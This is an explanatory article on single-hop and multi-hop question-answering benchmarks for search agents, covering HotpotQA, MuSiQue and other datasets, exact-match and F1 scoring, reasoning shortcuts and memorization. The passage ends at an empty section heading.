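# Multi-hop and single-hop question answering as tests of language-model agents

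## What single-hop and multi-hop questions ask of an agent

Question answering is the task of giving a short, checkable answer to a question in ordinary language. It is a common test for language models that can search a collection of documents before they reply. Researchers divide the test questions by how many separate facts each one requires. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives this example of a multi-hop question: "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" An agent must first find which company distributed the film (Summit Entertainment) and then who founded that company (Bernd Eichinger).

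Each step of finding a needed fact is called a hop, and the two smaller questions are called sub-questions. A single-hop question can be answered from one passage. A multi-hop question is meant to require facts from two or more passages, though some turn out to need only one. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) defines a hop by the number of contexts a reader must move between, so a question that takes three deductions from one paragraph is still single-hop.

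### One question, two searches

A search agent is a language model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to answer. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, described the agent's work as a loop. The agent keeps a working memory, which at the start holds only the question. At each step it fetches text, reasons, calls another tool or stops. It adds the result to its memory and chooses the next step based on everything there. When it stops or reaches a fixed limit of steps, the model writes its answer from what it has gathered.

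*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds such a loop out of ordinary text. The model writes some reasoning and then a search query between two markers. At the closing marker the model stops, a program runs the query over Wikipedia and pastes the five best passages into the text, and the model continues writing. On the *La La Land* question, a successful run would start with a search for the film's distributor, which would return a passage naming Summit Entertainment. Only then would the model have grounds to search for the founder of Summit Entertainment, and it would answer "Bernd Eichinger" from the passage that search returned.

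Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages found by a search before it answers. Plain RAG searches once, with the original question. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, distinguished agents from fixed pipelines by who controls the order of steps. The designer of a fixed pipeline sets the order in advance, while an agent decides as it works whether to search, how to word each query, and how many times to search.

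For the *La La Land* question, a single search with the question's own words will most likely return text about the film. The second hop needs the passage about Summit Entertainment, a name that does not appear in the question. The film's passage does not name the founder either, because when Ho and colleagues generated questions of this sort, they required the first passage to mention the company but not the founder. Plain RAG can still succeed if the company's article happens to rank high for some other reason, but nothing in the method makes that likely.

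In *APEX-Searcher*, Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a planning model that splits a question into sub-questions and shows where one depends on another. It writes "#1" wherever the answer to the first sub-question belongs, as in "What city is #1 from?" The system cannot run this second query until it has answered the first.

The dependence can be weaker than this. *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which city is home to the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. The agent searches for "Oberoi family" together with "hotel", learns that the family is the majority shareholder in the parent company of The Oberoi Group, and then searches for that group's head office. The question already contains most of the group's name, so one search has a fair chance of finding both passages. The researchers still discarded training examples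 in which the agent's reasoning named the group before any search result did.

### Bridge and comparison questions

Summit Entertainment is the bridge entity in the *La La Land* question, meaning the unnamed person, place or thing that answers the first step and is needed for the next. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term with a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, where the bridge is Thom Yorke. It also includes comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. A reader can look up the two players in either order, or at the same time, and then compare them.

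The difference between bridge and comparison questions matters a lot for a system that searches. Yang and colleagues tested one reading model in two settings. In the easier setting, it received ten paragraphs that included the two it needed. In the harder one, a single search had to pick ten paragraphs from more than five million in Wikipedia. Token F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, fell from 59.1 to 30.4 out of 100 on bridge questions, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. Since the reading model stayed the same, the search must account for most of the fall. The researchers explained that comparison questions usually name both entities, which makes both passages easy to find. Their reading model is long out of date, but the explanation concerns the wording of the questions, so it also applies to a current model that searches once.

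Some comparison questions can be answered from a single article. Yang and colleagues pointed out that the Iron Maiden article alone is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" They preferred to ask whether the two bands are from the same country. That question requires both articles, but a random yes-or-no guess is right half the time.

A question can also combine the two types. To say whether the director of *La La Land* or the director of *Tenet* was born first, an agent has to identify both directors, who are the bridge entities, and then compare their birth dates. A question's wording can also hide its hops. "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" takes two hops in Ho and colleagues' dataset, first to Lincoln's mother and then to her father, though it looks like a request for one fact.

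### Seven datasets

Tests of search agents have largely settled on the same seven collections of questions, three single-hop and four multi-hop.

Natural Questions consists of real queries that people typed into Google Search, with answers from Wikipedia. The usual test set has 3,610 questions. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,956 questions and answers written by quiz enthusiasts and collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. For example, one question is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*.

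In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They turned these facts into questions using 16 templates, such as "Who is the author of [subj]?" They included many subjects with few Wikipedia page views because language models store little information about obscure subjects.

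Single-hop questions can be hard. In a sample of 100 TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia documents, Joshi and colleagues found that 40% needed information scattered over several sentences. Search results can also mislead a model. The language model GPT-3 answered the PopQA question "Who was the director of Black?" from memory with the reference answer, Sanjay Leela Bhansali. When Mallen and colleagues added a search, it returned a passage about an American director called Noel Black, and the model changed its answer to him.

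HotpotQA has the most natural language of the multi-hop sets. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that needed both, as the Radiohead question does. They collected 112,779 questions, though some can be answered from a single passage. 2WikiMultihopQA, the source of the *La La Land* question, is larger and more mechanical. Ho and colleagues generated its 192,606 questions from templates, Wikipedia and Wikidata.

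*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) chains existing single-hop questions into 24,814 longer ones of two to four hops. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" joins a question about the first president (Sam Nujoma) to one about his successor (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Bamboogle has only 125 two-hop questions, written by hand and chosen because a popular search engine failed to answer them.

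Bamboogle has 125 questions, so one answer moves the score by 0.8 percentage points. For a system that gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way. The same margin is under one point on the 12,576 questions that researchers usually take from 2WikiMultihopQA. When a paper averages the datasets with equal weight, Bamboogle counts as much as the larger datasets despite its wider margin of error.

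Scores for search agents also measure a different task from the scores in the papers that introduced HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Those papers mostly supplied ten or twenty paragraphs with each question, including the ones needed to answer it. The ReSearch experiments did not use these paragraphs, so the agent had to find its evidence in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Salemi and colleagues also used a 2018 copy, split into 21 million passages.

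### Exact match and token F1

A program usually marks the answers. Exact match, or EM, first normalizes both the answer and the reference: it turns capitals into lower case, deletes punctuation and removes the articles "a", "an" and "the". If the two strings are then identical the score is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Token F1 applies the same normalization but gives credit for overlap. Let P (precision) be the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and R (recall) the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. Then

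F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R),

and F1 is 0 if they share no word. Where a question has several accepted references, the best score counts.

Suppose the reference is "from 1986 to 2013" and the answer is "1986 to 2013". EM is 0 because the strings differ by one word. Precision is 1 because all three words of the answer are in the reference, and recall is 0.75 because three of the reference's four words are in the answer. F1 is therefore 1.5 / 1.75, or 0.86. A reader would accept the answer as correct, so both EM and F1 are too low. F1 can also be too high. The wrong answer "1986 to 2012" scores 0.57 because it shares two words with the reference.

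EM rejects some correct answers because of their wording, so it partly measures whether a system has learned the expected style. Developers train for that style: the ReSearch and GrepSeek agents both learned from a reward based on token F1, which favours a bare name or date over a full sentence. Mallen and colleagues counted a PopQA answer as correct if any part of it matched an accepted answer. This rule is more lenient than EM, so their figures are not directly comparable with later EM figures on PopQA.

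### Why researchers use both kinds

An agent may score badly on MuSiQue for several reasons. The search engine may have missed the relevant passages, or the model may have misread them or answered with a sentence where the scoring program needed a name. The agent may also have failed to use a first finding to form a second search and combine the results, which is the ability multi-hop questions are meant to test. Single-hop questions can expose all of these problems except the last, so the single-hop score serves as an experimental control. If an agent does well on single-hop questions and badly on multi-hop ones, the extra steps are the likely cause, provided the two sets of questions are otherwise alike.

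Salemi and colleagues' results show how the control works in practice. The table gives token F1 for one language model, Qwen3.5-9B, in three conditions: closed-book (from memory, with no search), plain RAG, and Search-O1, a search agent that relies only on instructions, without further training. Plain RAG and Search-O1 use the same search engine.

| Dataset | Kind | Test questions | Closed-book | Plain RAG | Search agent |
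|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | single-hop | 3,610 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| TriviaQA | single-hop | 11,313 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| PopQA | single-hop | 14,267 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop | 7,405 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | multi-hop | 12,576 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| MuSiQue | multi-hop | 2,417 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Bamboogle | multi-hop | 125 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

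A single search provides most of the benefit of searching on the single-hop sets. Letting the model search repeatedly changes those scores by at most three points and lowers two of them. Repeated search helps on all four multi-hop sets, by 3 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and by 28 on Bamboogle. This gain more likely comes from the repeated searching itself than from better reading or a better answer style, since the model and the search engine are the same in both columns and the single-hop scores hardly change.

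Single-hop questions are just as useful as a control when a method fails. In the same experiments, Salemi and colleagues ran IRCoT, an earlier method that alternates written reasoning with searches. With this search engine, it scored below plain RAG on every multi-hop set, by 19 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. It also scored 5 to 8 points lower on the three single-hop sets, so at least some of the problem is more basic than a failure to chain facts.

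These comparisons hold the questions fixed and change the system. Comparing single-hop with multi-hop scores within a single column is much riskier, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Plain RAG scores 26 points higher on TriviaQA than on PopQA, though both are single-hop, but only 9 points higher on Natural Questions, which is single-hop, than on HotpotQA, which is multi-hop. How famous the subjects are can evidently matter more than an extra hop. In the closed-book column, where the model has no search, it does better on Ho and colleagues' multi-hop dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, than on Natural Questions, probably because it can guess. About half of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions are comparisons of some kind, and many of those offer two options or call for a yes or no.

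The scoring method also affects the datasets differently. In the ReSearch experiments, plain RAG with a smaller model scored 31.9% on HotpotQA by exact match and 49.6% by a model judge, a language model asked whether the answer means the same as the reference. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 25.8% by exact match and 29.5% by the judge. The gap between the two datasets is therefore about 6 points by exact match and 20 points by the judge.

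### How far a score should fall

A lower score on multi-hop questions does not by itself show that a system has trouble combining facts, since each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If a system gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it gets both right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. Trivedi and colleagues gave the general rule that if the probability of success at each of k steps is p, the chance of completing the chain is at most p to the power k. At 80% a step, that makes 51% for three steps and 41% for four. MuSiQue has 1,252 two-hop test questions, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop, so the same system should score about 56% on them.

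Taking p from a single-hop dataset gives a poor prediction of multi-hop scores. The search agent in the table has an F1 of 0.48 on Natural Questions, which predicts 0.48², or about 0.23, on two-hop questions. Its actual score on HotpotQA is 0.47. F1 is not a probability, so the calculation is rough, but a result twice as high as the prediction needs explaining. The individual steps in HotpotQA may be easier than the average Google query, and some of its questions need only one step. A usable baseline requires asking the agent the sub-questions of the same multi-hop questions used in the test.

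The steps in a multi-hop question are rarely independent. Two independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time would both succeed in 64% of cases. The actual rate can be anywhere from 60%, if the failures never coincide, to 80%, if they always do. A subject's fame can raise the rate, because models answer more accurately about famous subjects, as Mallen and colleagues found, and related facts tend to be well known too. If each step succeeds 95% of the time in one half of the questions and 65% in the other, the average is still 80%, but both steps succeed in 66% of cases. An agent may also find the second fact in the passage that gave it the first, which raises the rate further. Text left over from the first search can lower the rate by making the agent miss the second fact, since models often overlook facts in the middle of long inputs, as Mishra and colleagues noted.

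A system can also reach the right answer by a shortcut that skips a step the question was meant to require. Trivedi and colleagues considered a system that attempts only the last step, so its chance of success does not shrink as the number of steps grows. On a four-hop question, a shortcut that works half the time succeeds more often than attempting all four steps with 80% accuracy on each, which works about 41% of the time.

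Two conditional probabilities separate these cases better than any overall score. Both require putting the full question and each of its sub-questions to the same system:

- composition failure rate = P(full question wrong | all sub-questions right)
- sub-question failure rate = P(at least one sub-question wrong | full question right)

The compositionality gap is how often a system gets a multi-hop question wrong after answering all its sub-questions correctly. It isolates failures to combine facts. A high sub-question failure rate on multi-hop questions the system got right suggests that it reached some of those answers without the intended reasoning steps.

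In a hypothetical test of 100 two-hop questions, an agent gets both sub-questions right for 64. It answers the full question correctly in 48 of those 64 cases and in 16 of the other 36. Its overall score is 64%, the same as the product of two steps that are each 80% accurate, but two kinds of failure offset each other in that total and can't be seen from it. The composition failure rate is 25%, because the agent gets the full question wrong in 16 of the 64 cases where it got both sub-questions right. The sub-question failure rate is also 25%, because it got at least one sub-question wrong in 16 of the 64 cases where it got the full question right.

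Both rates are noisy. Many agents pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, and some apparent failures to combine sub-answers are due only to this randomness. Exact match can also reject a correct sub-answer because of its wording, which raises the sub-question failure rate. A larger practical obstacle is that computing either rate requires the sub-questions and their answers. MuSiQue includes them because its questions are built from them, but the popular HotpotQA does not.

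## HotpotQA: two-hop questions that one passage can answer

HotpotQA has no sub-questions because people wrote its questions whole. Yang and colleagues hired the writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them pairs of paragraphs. In a pilot study, workers struggled to write meaningful questions about arbitrary paragraphs, so the researchers used Wikipedia's links to find related ones. They took the opening paragraph of every article and recorded which other articles it linked to. The subject of a linked article can usually serve as a bridge entity.

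Many links between articles were useless for writing questions. Articles often link to a country without having much in common with it, and few workers can write a good question about the IPv4 internet protocol. The researchers therefore chose 591 categories of popular pages by hand and drew bridge entities only from those. They aimed for three bridge questions to every comparison question. For comparisons, they paired entries from 42 lists of similar things, such as the world's highest mountains. Workers also marked the sentences that justified each answer, though these marks do not divide the question into steps.

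The researchers expected some questions to need only one paragraph and tried to keep these out of the test sets. They read a few questions from each of the most productive workers. If nearly all of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions into the training data. This step moved 18,089 questions. They then trained reading models on the rest and moved another 56,814 questions that the models answered correctly and with high confidence. The test questions come from what remained. In a sample of 100 questions, the researchers judged that about 6% needed only one paragraph and 2% had no answer in the text.

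In HotpotQA's easier setting, a system receives ten paragraphs, eight of which are distractors, or irrelevant paragraphs that share words with the question. In the harder setting, the system searches the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

A year later, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that one paragraph was enough far more than 6% of the time. Their model, built on BERT, a 2018 language model, could not combine paragraphs. It read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, each time proposing an answer and scoring how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. Its token F1 was 67.1 out of 100, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time.

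One question in the dataset asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, exists to protect. A reader is meant to learn from the reserve's paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and then from the bonobo's paragraph that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten supplied paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can ignore the reserve and find the answer by looking for an animal with a former name.

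Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions by hand and found 35 like this one. They called the problem weak distractors, because none of the other paragraphs offers a competing answer. If a distractor had described another animal with a former name, a reader would have needed the reserve's paragraph to choose between the two animals. Only 27 of the 100 questions needed two hops.

Another 26 contained more information than the answer required. The bonobo question would belong here if it asked for the former name of *Pan paniscus*, the ape that lives in the reserve. The Latin name is enough to find the right paragraph, so the reader doesn't need the detail about the reserve. In the paper's own example, the question asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds that the founder was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so the reader can ignore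 the description.

Eight questions asked for only one fact, as "What was the bonobo formerly called?" does. The remaining four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Those eight questions are close to Yang and colleagues' estimate of 6%. The large disagreement comes from the other 61 single-hop questions, and it is mostly about what counts as single-hop. A worker's question can refer to facts in both paragraphs even when a reader can find the answer in one. The relevant standard for a test is whether a system can reach the answer without the second paragraph, because the score depends only on the answer.

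A cruder experiment gave a similar result. Min and colleagues cut every question down to five words, starting from the question word, so the bonobo question became "What is the former name". Their model still scored 52.1, so most of its success came from identifying the type of answer needed.

People can use the same shortcuts. The researchers gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.4 F1. Another group saw the answer paragraph and the eight distractors, but not the other needed paragraph, and scored 82.1. A loss of 5 points is surprisingly small if 27% of bridge questions need both paragraphs. Some students probably guessed correctly among two or three plausible answers or already knew the missing fact. The sample of 200 questions also leaves a margin of error of several points.

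Comparison questions more often needed both paragraphs. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules and found that 45% required facts from both, such as the question of whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Another 36% required one or both, depending on the facts. For example, one paragraph can show that two things are not both magazines, but confirming that they are takes both paragraphs. Only 17% were clearly single-hop. The one-paragraph model did little better than chance on the first two groups, with an F1 of about 55, and scored 70.5 on the single-hop group.

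Stronger distractors only partly fix questions like the bonobo one. Min and colleagues ran a word search for each question, took the top 50 paragraphs, and kept the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it with distractors of this kind. When they chose only distractors about the same type of thing, such as other animals, the score fell to 40.7 and recovered to 58.4 after retraining. Much of the initial fall therefore came from unfamiliar distractors, and most of the questions still did not require the model to combine paragraphs.

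Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, applied the same idea to single sentences. Their model scored each sentence independently, and the top-scoring sentence contained the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random sentence. On SQuAD, a single-hop dataset that supplies one paragraph per question, the figure was 88.0%.

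One of their examples is the question about the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. The sentence that gives the answer, Delhi, also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so an agent can find it by matching words, without learning how the family is connected to The Oberoi Group.

The 57.2% is not the share of questions that one sentence can answer, because finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it. Chen and Durrett acknowledged that some sentences contain several plausible answers. They also made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA with ten options per question. A model that saw the question and options but no text chose correctly 68.0% of the time, and two models that read the text scored only 68.8% and 70.0%. The wrong options were names picked at random from the paragraphs, so many were probably the wrong type of answer. These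 results are good evidence against multiple-choice versions of the dataset, but search agents have to answer without options.

### Searching all of Wikipedia

The best reply to the criticism is that search agents do not receive ten paragraphs either. In the open-Wikipedia setting, a reader cannot look for the only animal, because Wikipedia describes thousands of them. The one-paragraph model's F1 dropped to about 38 there. The 35 questions with weak distractors could require two hops in this setting, which would raise the number of two-hop questions from 27 to as many as 62 out of 100. The 26 questions with redundant information and the 8 that ask for one fact remain single-hop however large the collection is.

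The fall to 38 makes the open setting look more resistant to shortcuts than it is, because the search engine often failed to find the right text. For the bonobo question, it missed the paragraph about bonobos because the question does not contain the word. Min and colleagues measured this effect by adding the two needed paragraphs to the 500 retrieved for each question, which raised their model's score from 39.1 to 53.1.

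The model scored 28 points lower with 500 retrieved paragraphs than with the ten supplied ones. About 14 of those points were lost because needed paragraphs were missing, and the other 14 because there were more wrong paragraphs. Current agents use search engines that are much better than the word matching of 2019. These find more of the needed paragraphs, so they should also bring back some of the shortcuts.

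### Asking the sub-questions

Even when a question has a shortcut, a system may not use it. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, tested whether three leading systems could answer the sub-questions of the questions they got right. They used a program to split HotpotQA bridge questions in two. The answer to the first sub-question is the bridge entity, and the answer to the second is the same as the answer to the full question. Annotators then corrected the results and removed questions that did not need two hops, until 1,000 remained. The annotators saw the two needed paragraphs but not the distractors, so questions like the bonobo one could still pass.

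One of the 1,000 questions is what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. A system correctly answered "1999", but when the researchers asked it which film it was, it answered *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film among the distractors. It may have found the year just from the text near the band's name.

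The table gives the results for DFGN, a 2019 system that links the people, places and things in the supplied paragraphs into a graph. Each figure is a percentage of the 1,000 questions.

| Full question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | Exact match | Looser matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 23.0 | 36.3 |
| right | right | wrong | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| right | wrong | right | 17.9 | 16.4 |
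| right | wrong | wrong | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| wrong | right | right | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16.5 | 9.5 |

DFGN answered 58.1% of the full questions correctly by exact match (the sum of the first four rows). On 35.1% of all questions, it answered the full question correctly but got at least one sub-question wrong. It therefore got a sub-question wrong in 60% (35.1 / 58.1) of the full questions it answered correctly, compared with about 50% for the other two systems.

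DFGN answered both sub-questions and the full question correctly in 23.0% of cases. In another 4.9%, it answered both sub-questions correctly but got the full question wrong. Its composition failure rate was therefore 4.9 / (23.0 + 4.9), or 18%.

The 60% means that most of DFGN's correct answers are poor evidence that it followed the intended steps. Its scores on the sub-questions also suggest this. It answered 54.6% of the first sub-questions and 49.3% of the second ones correctly. If it had needed both steps and they had succeeded independently, it would have got about 27% of the full questions right, but it got more than twice that. Correlation between the steps does not explain the difference, because DFGN got both sub-questions right only 27.9% of the time, close to the rate expected if the steps were independent.

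Only about half of the 60% looks like a skipped step. Cases where DFGN missed the bridge entity but answered the second sub-question, as in the Guns N' Roses example, account for 17.9 points. Another 17.2 points come from cases where it got the second sub-question wrong even though it had given the same answer to the full question. Skipping the first step cannot explain these failures, because the second sub-question already names the bridge entity and should be easier. DFGN more likely failed because it had been trained on long HotpotQA questions and handled short ones badly. The sub-question failure rate therefore reflects both shortcuts and sensitivity to wording.

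The 18% means that DFGN seldom failed to combine facts that it could find separately. It got 41.9% of the full questions wrong, and for most of these (37% of all questions) it also got at least one sub-question wrong. Training it to combine facts better would therefore have fixed few of its errors.

Exact match inflates both rates because it rejects some correct answers over small differences in wording. Tang, Ng and Tung noticed this and also tried a looser rule, which accepts an answer if its token F1 is above 0.8, or if its F1 is above 0.6 and either the answer or the reference answer contains the other. Under this rule, DFGN's sub-question failure rate drops from 60% to 49% and its composition failure rate from 18% to 10%, so wording accounts for about a fifth of the first rate and nearly half of the second. The main result still holds, since DFGN got at least one sub-question wrong in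 almost half of the questions it answered correctly.

### What current models know without searching

All of these systems are from 2019 and read paragraphs that someone else had chosen. Current agents do their own searching, and their language models store far more facts. You, Yu and Zhang (2026), who introduce a new set of questions in *AgenticRAGTracer*, argue that older datasets overstate how many steps such an agent needs. One of their HotpotQA examples asks for the White House chief of staff, born in 1950, who took office when Elaine Duke became acting Secretary of Homeland Security.

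The agent planned three searches: one for the date Duke started, one for the chief of staff who took office on that date, and one for that person's year of birth. The first search returned Duke's article, which mentions that John F. Kelly became chief of staff at the same time. The agent then stopped searching and answered "John F. Kelly". It never checked the year of birth, which was redundant in the same way as the description of the founder of Kaiser Ventures. The dataset's reference answer is "John Francis Kelly", so the agent's answer would fail exact match. It would also fail the looser rule, because the token F1 is 0.67 and neither name contains the other.

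Their other example, a MuSiQue question, has the opposite fault. It asks for the spouse of the musician who performed the album *Green*. The musician is Steve Hillage, and the reference answer is Miquette Giraudy. The supporting passage describes Hillage as Giraudy's partner but does not mention a marriage, so an agent that relies on the passage cannot be sure of the answer. You, Yu and Zhang picked these two cases by hand and did not count others, so the cases show what can go wrong with the older datasets but not how often it does.

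*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models closed-book, giving them HotpotQA questions without any text. By exact match, GPT-4o answered 41% correctly, DeepSeek-V3 39% and Qwen3-32B 26%. The same models scored between 7% and 27% on MuSiQue. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026) found a similar figure for a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, which answered 39.5% of 1,000 HotpotQA questions from memory. Its token F1 was 53.2, so exact match probably rejected some correct answers.

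A correct closed-book answer does not prove that a question is single-hop. The model may have remembered two facts and combined them, guessed between two options, or seen the question and its answer in its training data. Fang and colleagues tried to detect that last case by giving the models the text again and rewording the questions without changing their meaning. On HotpotQA, seven of the nine models scored lower, GPT-4o by 12 points, which they treated as a sign of memorization. But the other two models scored higher, and one of them gained 17 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, so rewording evidently changes scores for other reasons too.

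Their other test is more convincing. They rewrote questions to contradict the originals, so that the old answer should be wrong, and let the models say they did not know. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40% of these HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o to 18% and DeepSeek-V3 to 13%. Some models clearly answer from memory even when given the text, though how often they do so varies a lot.

Jenkins and colleagues compared three setups that help show how much of a search agent's score depends on searching several times. They tested Gemini 3 Flash from memory, with a single search, and inside their agent GRASP, which splits a question into sub-questions and searches for each one. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

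| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 39.5 | 17.8 |
| One search | 57.2 | 26.6 |
| GRASP agent | 63.1 | 50.5 |

On HotpotQA, the model gets 63% of the agent's score without searching, and the agent beats a single search by only 6 points. On MuSiQue, which was designed to block shortcuts, the model gets 35% of the agent's score without searching, and the agent beats a single search by 24 points. Not all of this lead comes from repeated searching, because GRASP also stores its documents in a different form. But that difference applies to both datasets, so it does not easily explain why the lead is four times as large on MuSiQue.

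Jenkins and colleagues called HotpotQA the least informative dataset in their experiments. They had a motive for discounting it, since a rival system that alternates reasoning with searches beat theirs on it, 67.8 to 63.1. Their results still support the claim, because an agent that never learned to use one search result to plan the next could score within a few points of one that did.

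## MuSiQue: multi-hop questions built from single-hop ones

HotpotQA's writers wrote each question as a whole, and other researchers later worked out how many needed both paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues instead built MuSiQue by linking existing single-hop questions into chains, discarding links where a model could answer the later question without the earlier answer. They developed this method from a test they had published a year earlier.

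### Disconnected reasoning

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, gave this example: "Which country became independent when the Cold War began?" A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the Cold War began in 1947, then use that year to identify India in another. But if only one of the supplied paragraphs gives a date of independence, a model can answer "India" without using the year. It can also find the Cold War paragraph separately, and so appear to have combined the two. The researchers called this disconnected reasoning.

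The researchers test a model by giving it the same question twice, removing a different one of the two needed paragraphs each time, so the model never sees both together. If the more confident of its two answers is right, the model did not need to connect the paragraphs. When a question needs more than two paragraphs, the researchers try every way of splitting them into two groups (seven ways for four paragraphs), and one success is enough to show that the model did not need to connect them all.

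XLNet, a 2019 language model, had a token F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but the test attributed only 17.5 of those points to combining paragraphs. A much simpler 2018 model got about as many points that way, so most of XLNet's lead over it came from better use of shortcuts.

The test cannot distinguish a shortcut in the text from a fact the model remembers. A model that already knows when the Cold War began does not need the paragraph, even if it then uses the year as intended. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, which matters much more for current models than it did for XLNet.

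### Building a question from its parts

For MuSiQue, the group turned the test into a rule for choosing questions. Suppose that question q₁ has the answer a₁, and that question q₂, which mentions a₁, has the answer a₂. Let M be a strong question-answering model and C the supplied paragraphs. The pair is acceptable if

- M(q₂ with a₁ deleted, C) ≠ a₂, and
- M(q₁, no text) ≠ a₁ and M(q₂, no text) ≠ a₂.

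The first line requires the second step to depend on the first. The second line requires the model to read the paragraphs instead of answering from memory. In a longer chain, the first condition applies to every link and the second to every sub-question.

One of the finished questions is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" It has three parts:

1. At what location did Billy Giles die? (Belfast)
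2. What part of the UK is Belfast located in? (Northern Ireland)
3. What is the unit of currency in Northern Ireland? (pound sterling)

The single-hop questions came from five datasets based on English Wikipedia, including Natural Questions and SQuAD. The researchers first dropped every question that none of five trained models could get even partly right, since many of these probably had faulty reference answers. They worried that small error rates would add up. If 5% of single-hop questions are faulty, about 19% of four-hop questions will contain at least one faulty question.

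Two questions can form a link if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second, as "Belfast" does here. The questions must also come from different paragraphs, and the first must not contain the answer to the second. Since two things can share a name, three programs checked that both mentions referred to the same entity. The people who later wrote the full questions rejected only 8% of the pairs.

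The researchers then checked whether the later question in each pair depended on the earlier one. They deleted the linking name, which turns the third part into "What is the unit of currency in ___?", and gave the question to two models along with the needed paragraph and nine distractors. They discarded the question if the models did too well at answering it and at picking out the needed paragraph, and kept only 26.5% of these later questions. They also gave models the earlier question of each pair without any text, and kept 74.5% of those.

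How strict the rule is depends on the model that applies it, and both filters used versions of Longformer, a language model from 2020. "What part of the UK is Belfast located in?" is the first question in the pair that ends with the currency, so it must have passed the no-text filter. Almost any current model can answer it without a text, and can also give the pound as Belfast's currency, which makes the second step unnecessary.

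The surviving pairs can form longer questions of six shapes. Some are chains like the Billy Giles question. In others, two steps are independent and a third depends on both answers. The researchers then divided the questions so that the training set shared no sub-question, answer or needed paragraph with the test sets.

Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, the researchers joined the sub-questions into one search query and deleted the intermediate answers, so the query for the Billy Giles question would not contain "Belfast" or "Northern Ireland". They searched only among paragraphs that answered other single-hop questions in their collection, so a model can't pick out the needed paragraphs just because they look like text that people write questions about.

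Seventeen crowd workers, chosen from 100 applicants, then combined the single-hop questions into multi-hop ones. They saw the single-hop questions with the paragraph for each, and had to write a question that used information from every part and had the same answer as the last part.

Finally, the researchers made a second version of each question that has no answer in the supplied text. They chose one part at random and made sure none of the 20 paragraphs contained its answer. If they chose the first part of the Billy Giles question, no paragraph would mention Belfast. The question's wording stays the same, but the right response is that the text is insufficient. A system scores zero on a pair unless it judges both versions correctly. One of the researchers checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with the label on 45.

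These versions are of little use for testing search agents, because an agent can still find Belfast on Wikipedia after it has been removed from the 20 paragraphs. Researchers normally give agents only the answerable questions.

### How well the filters worked

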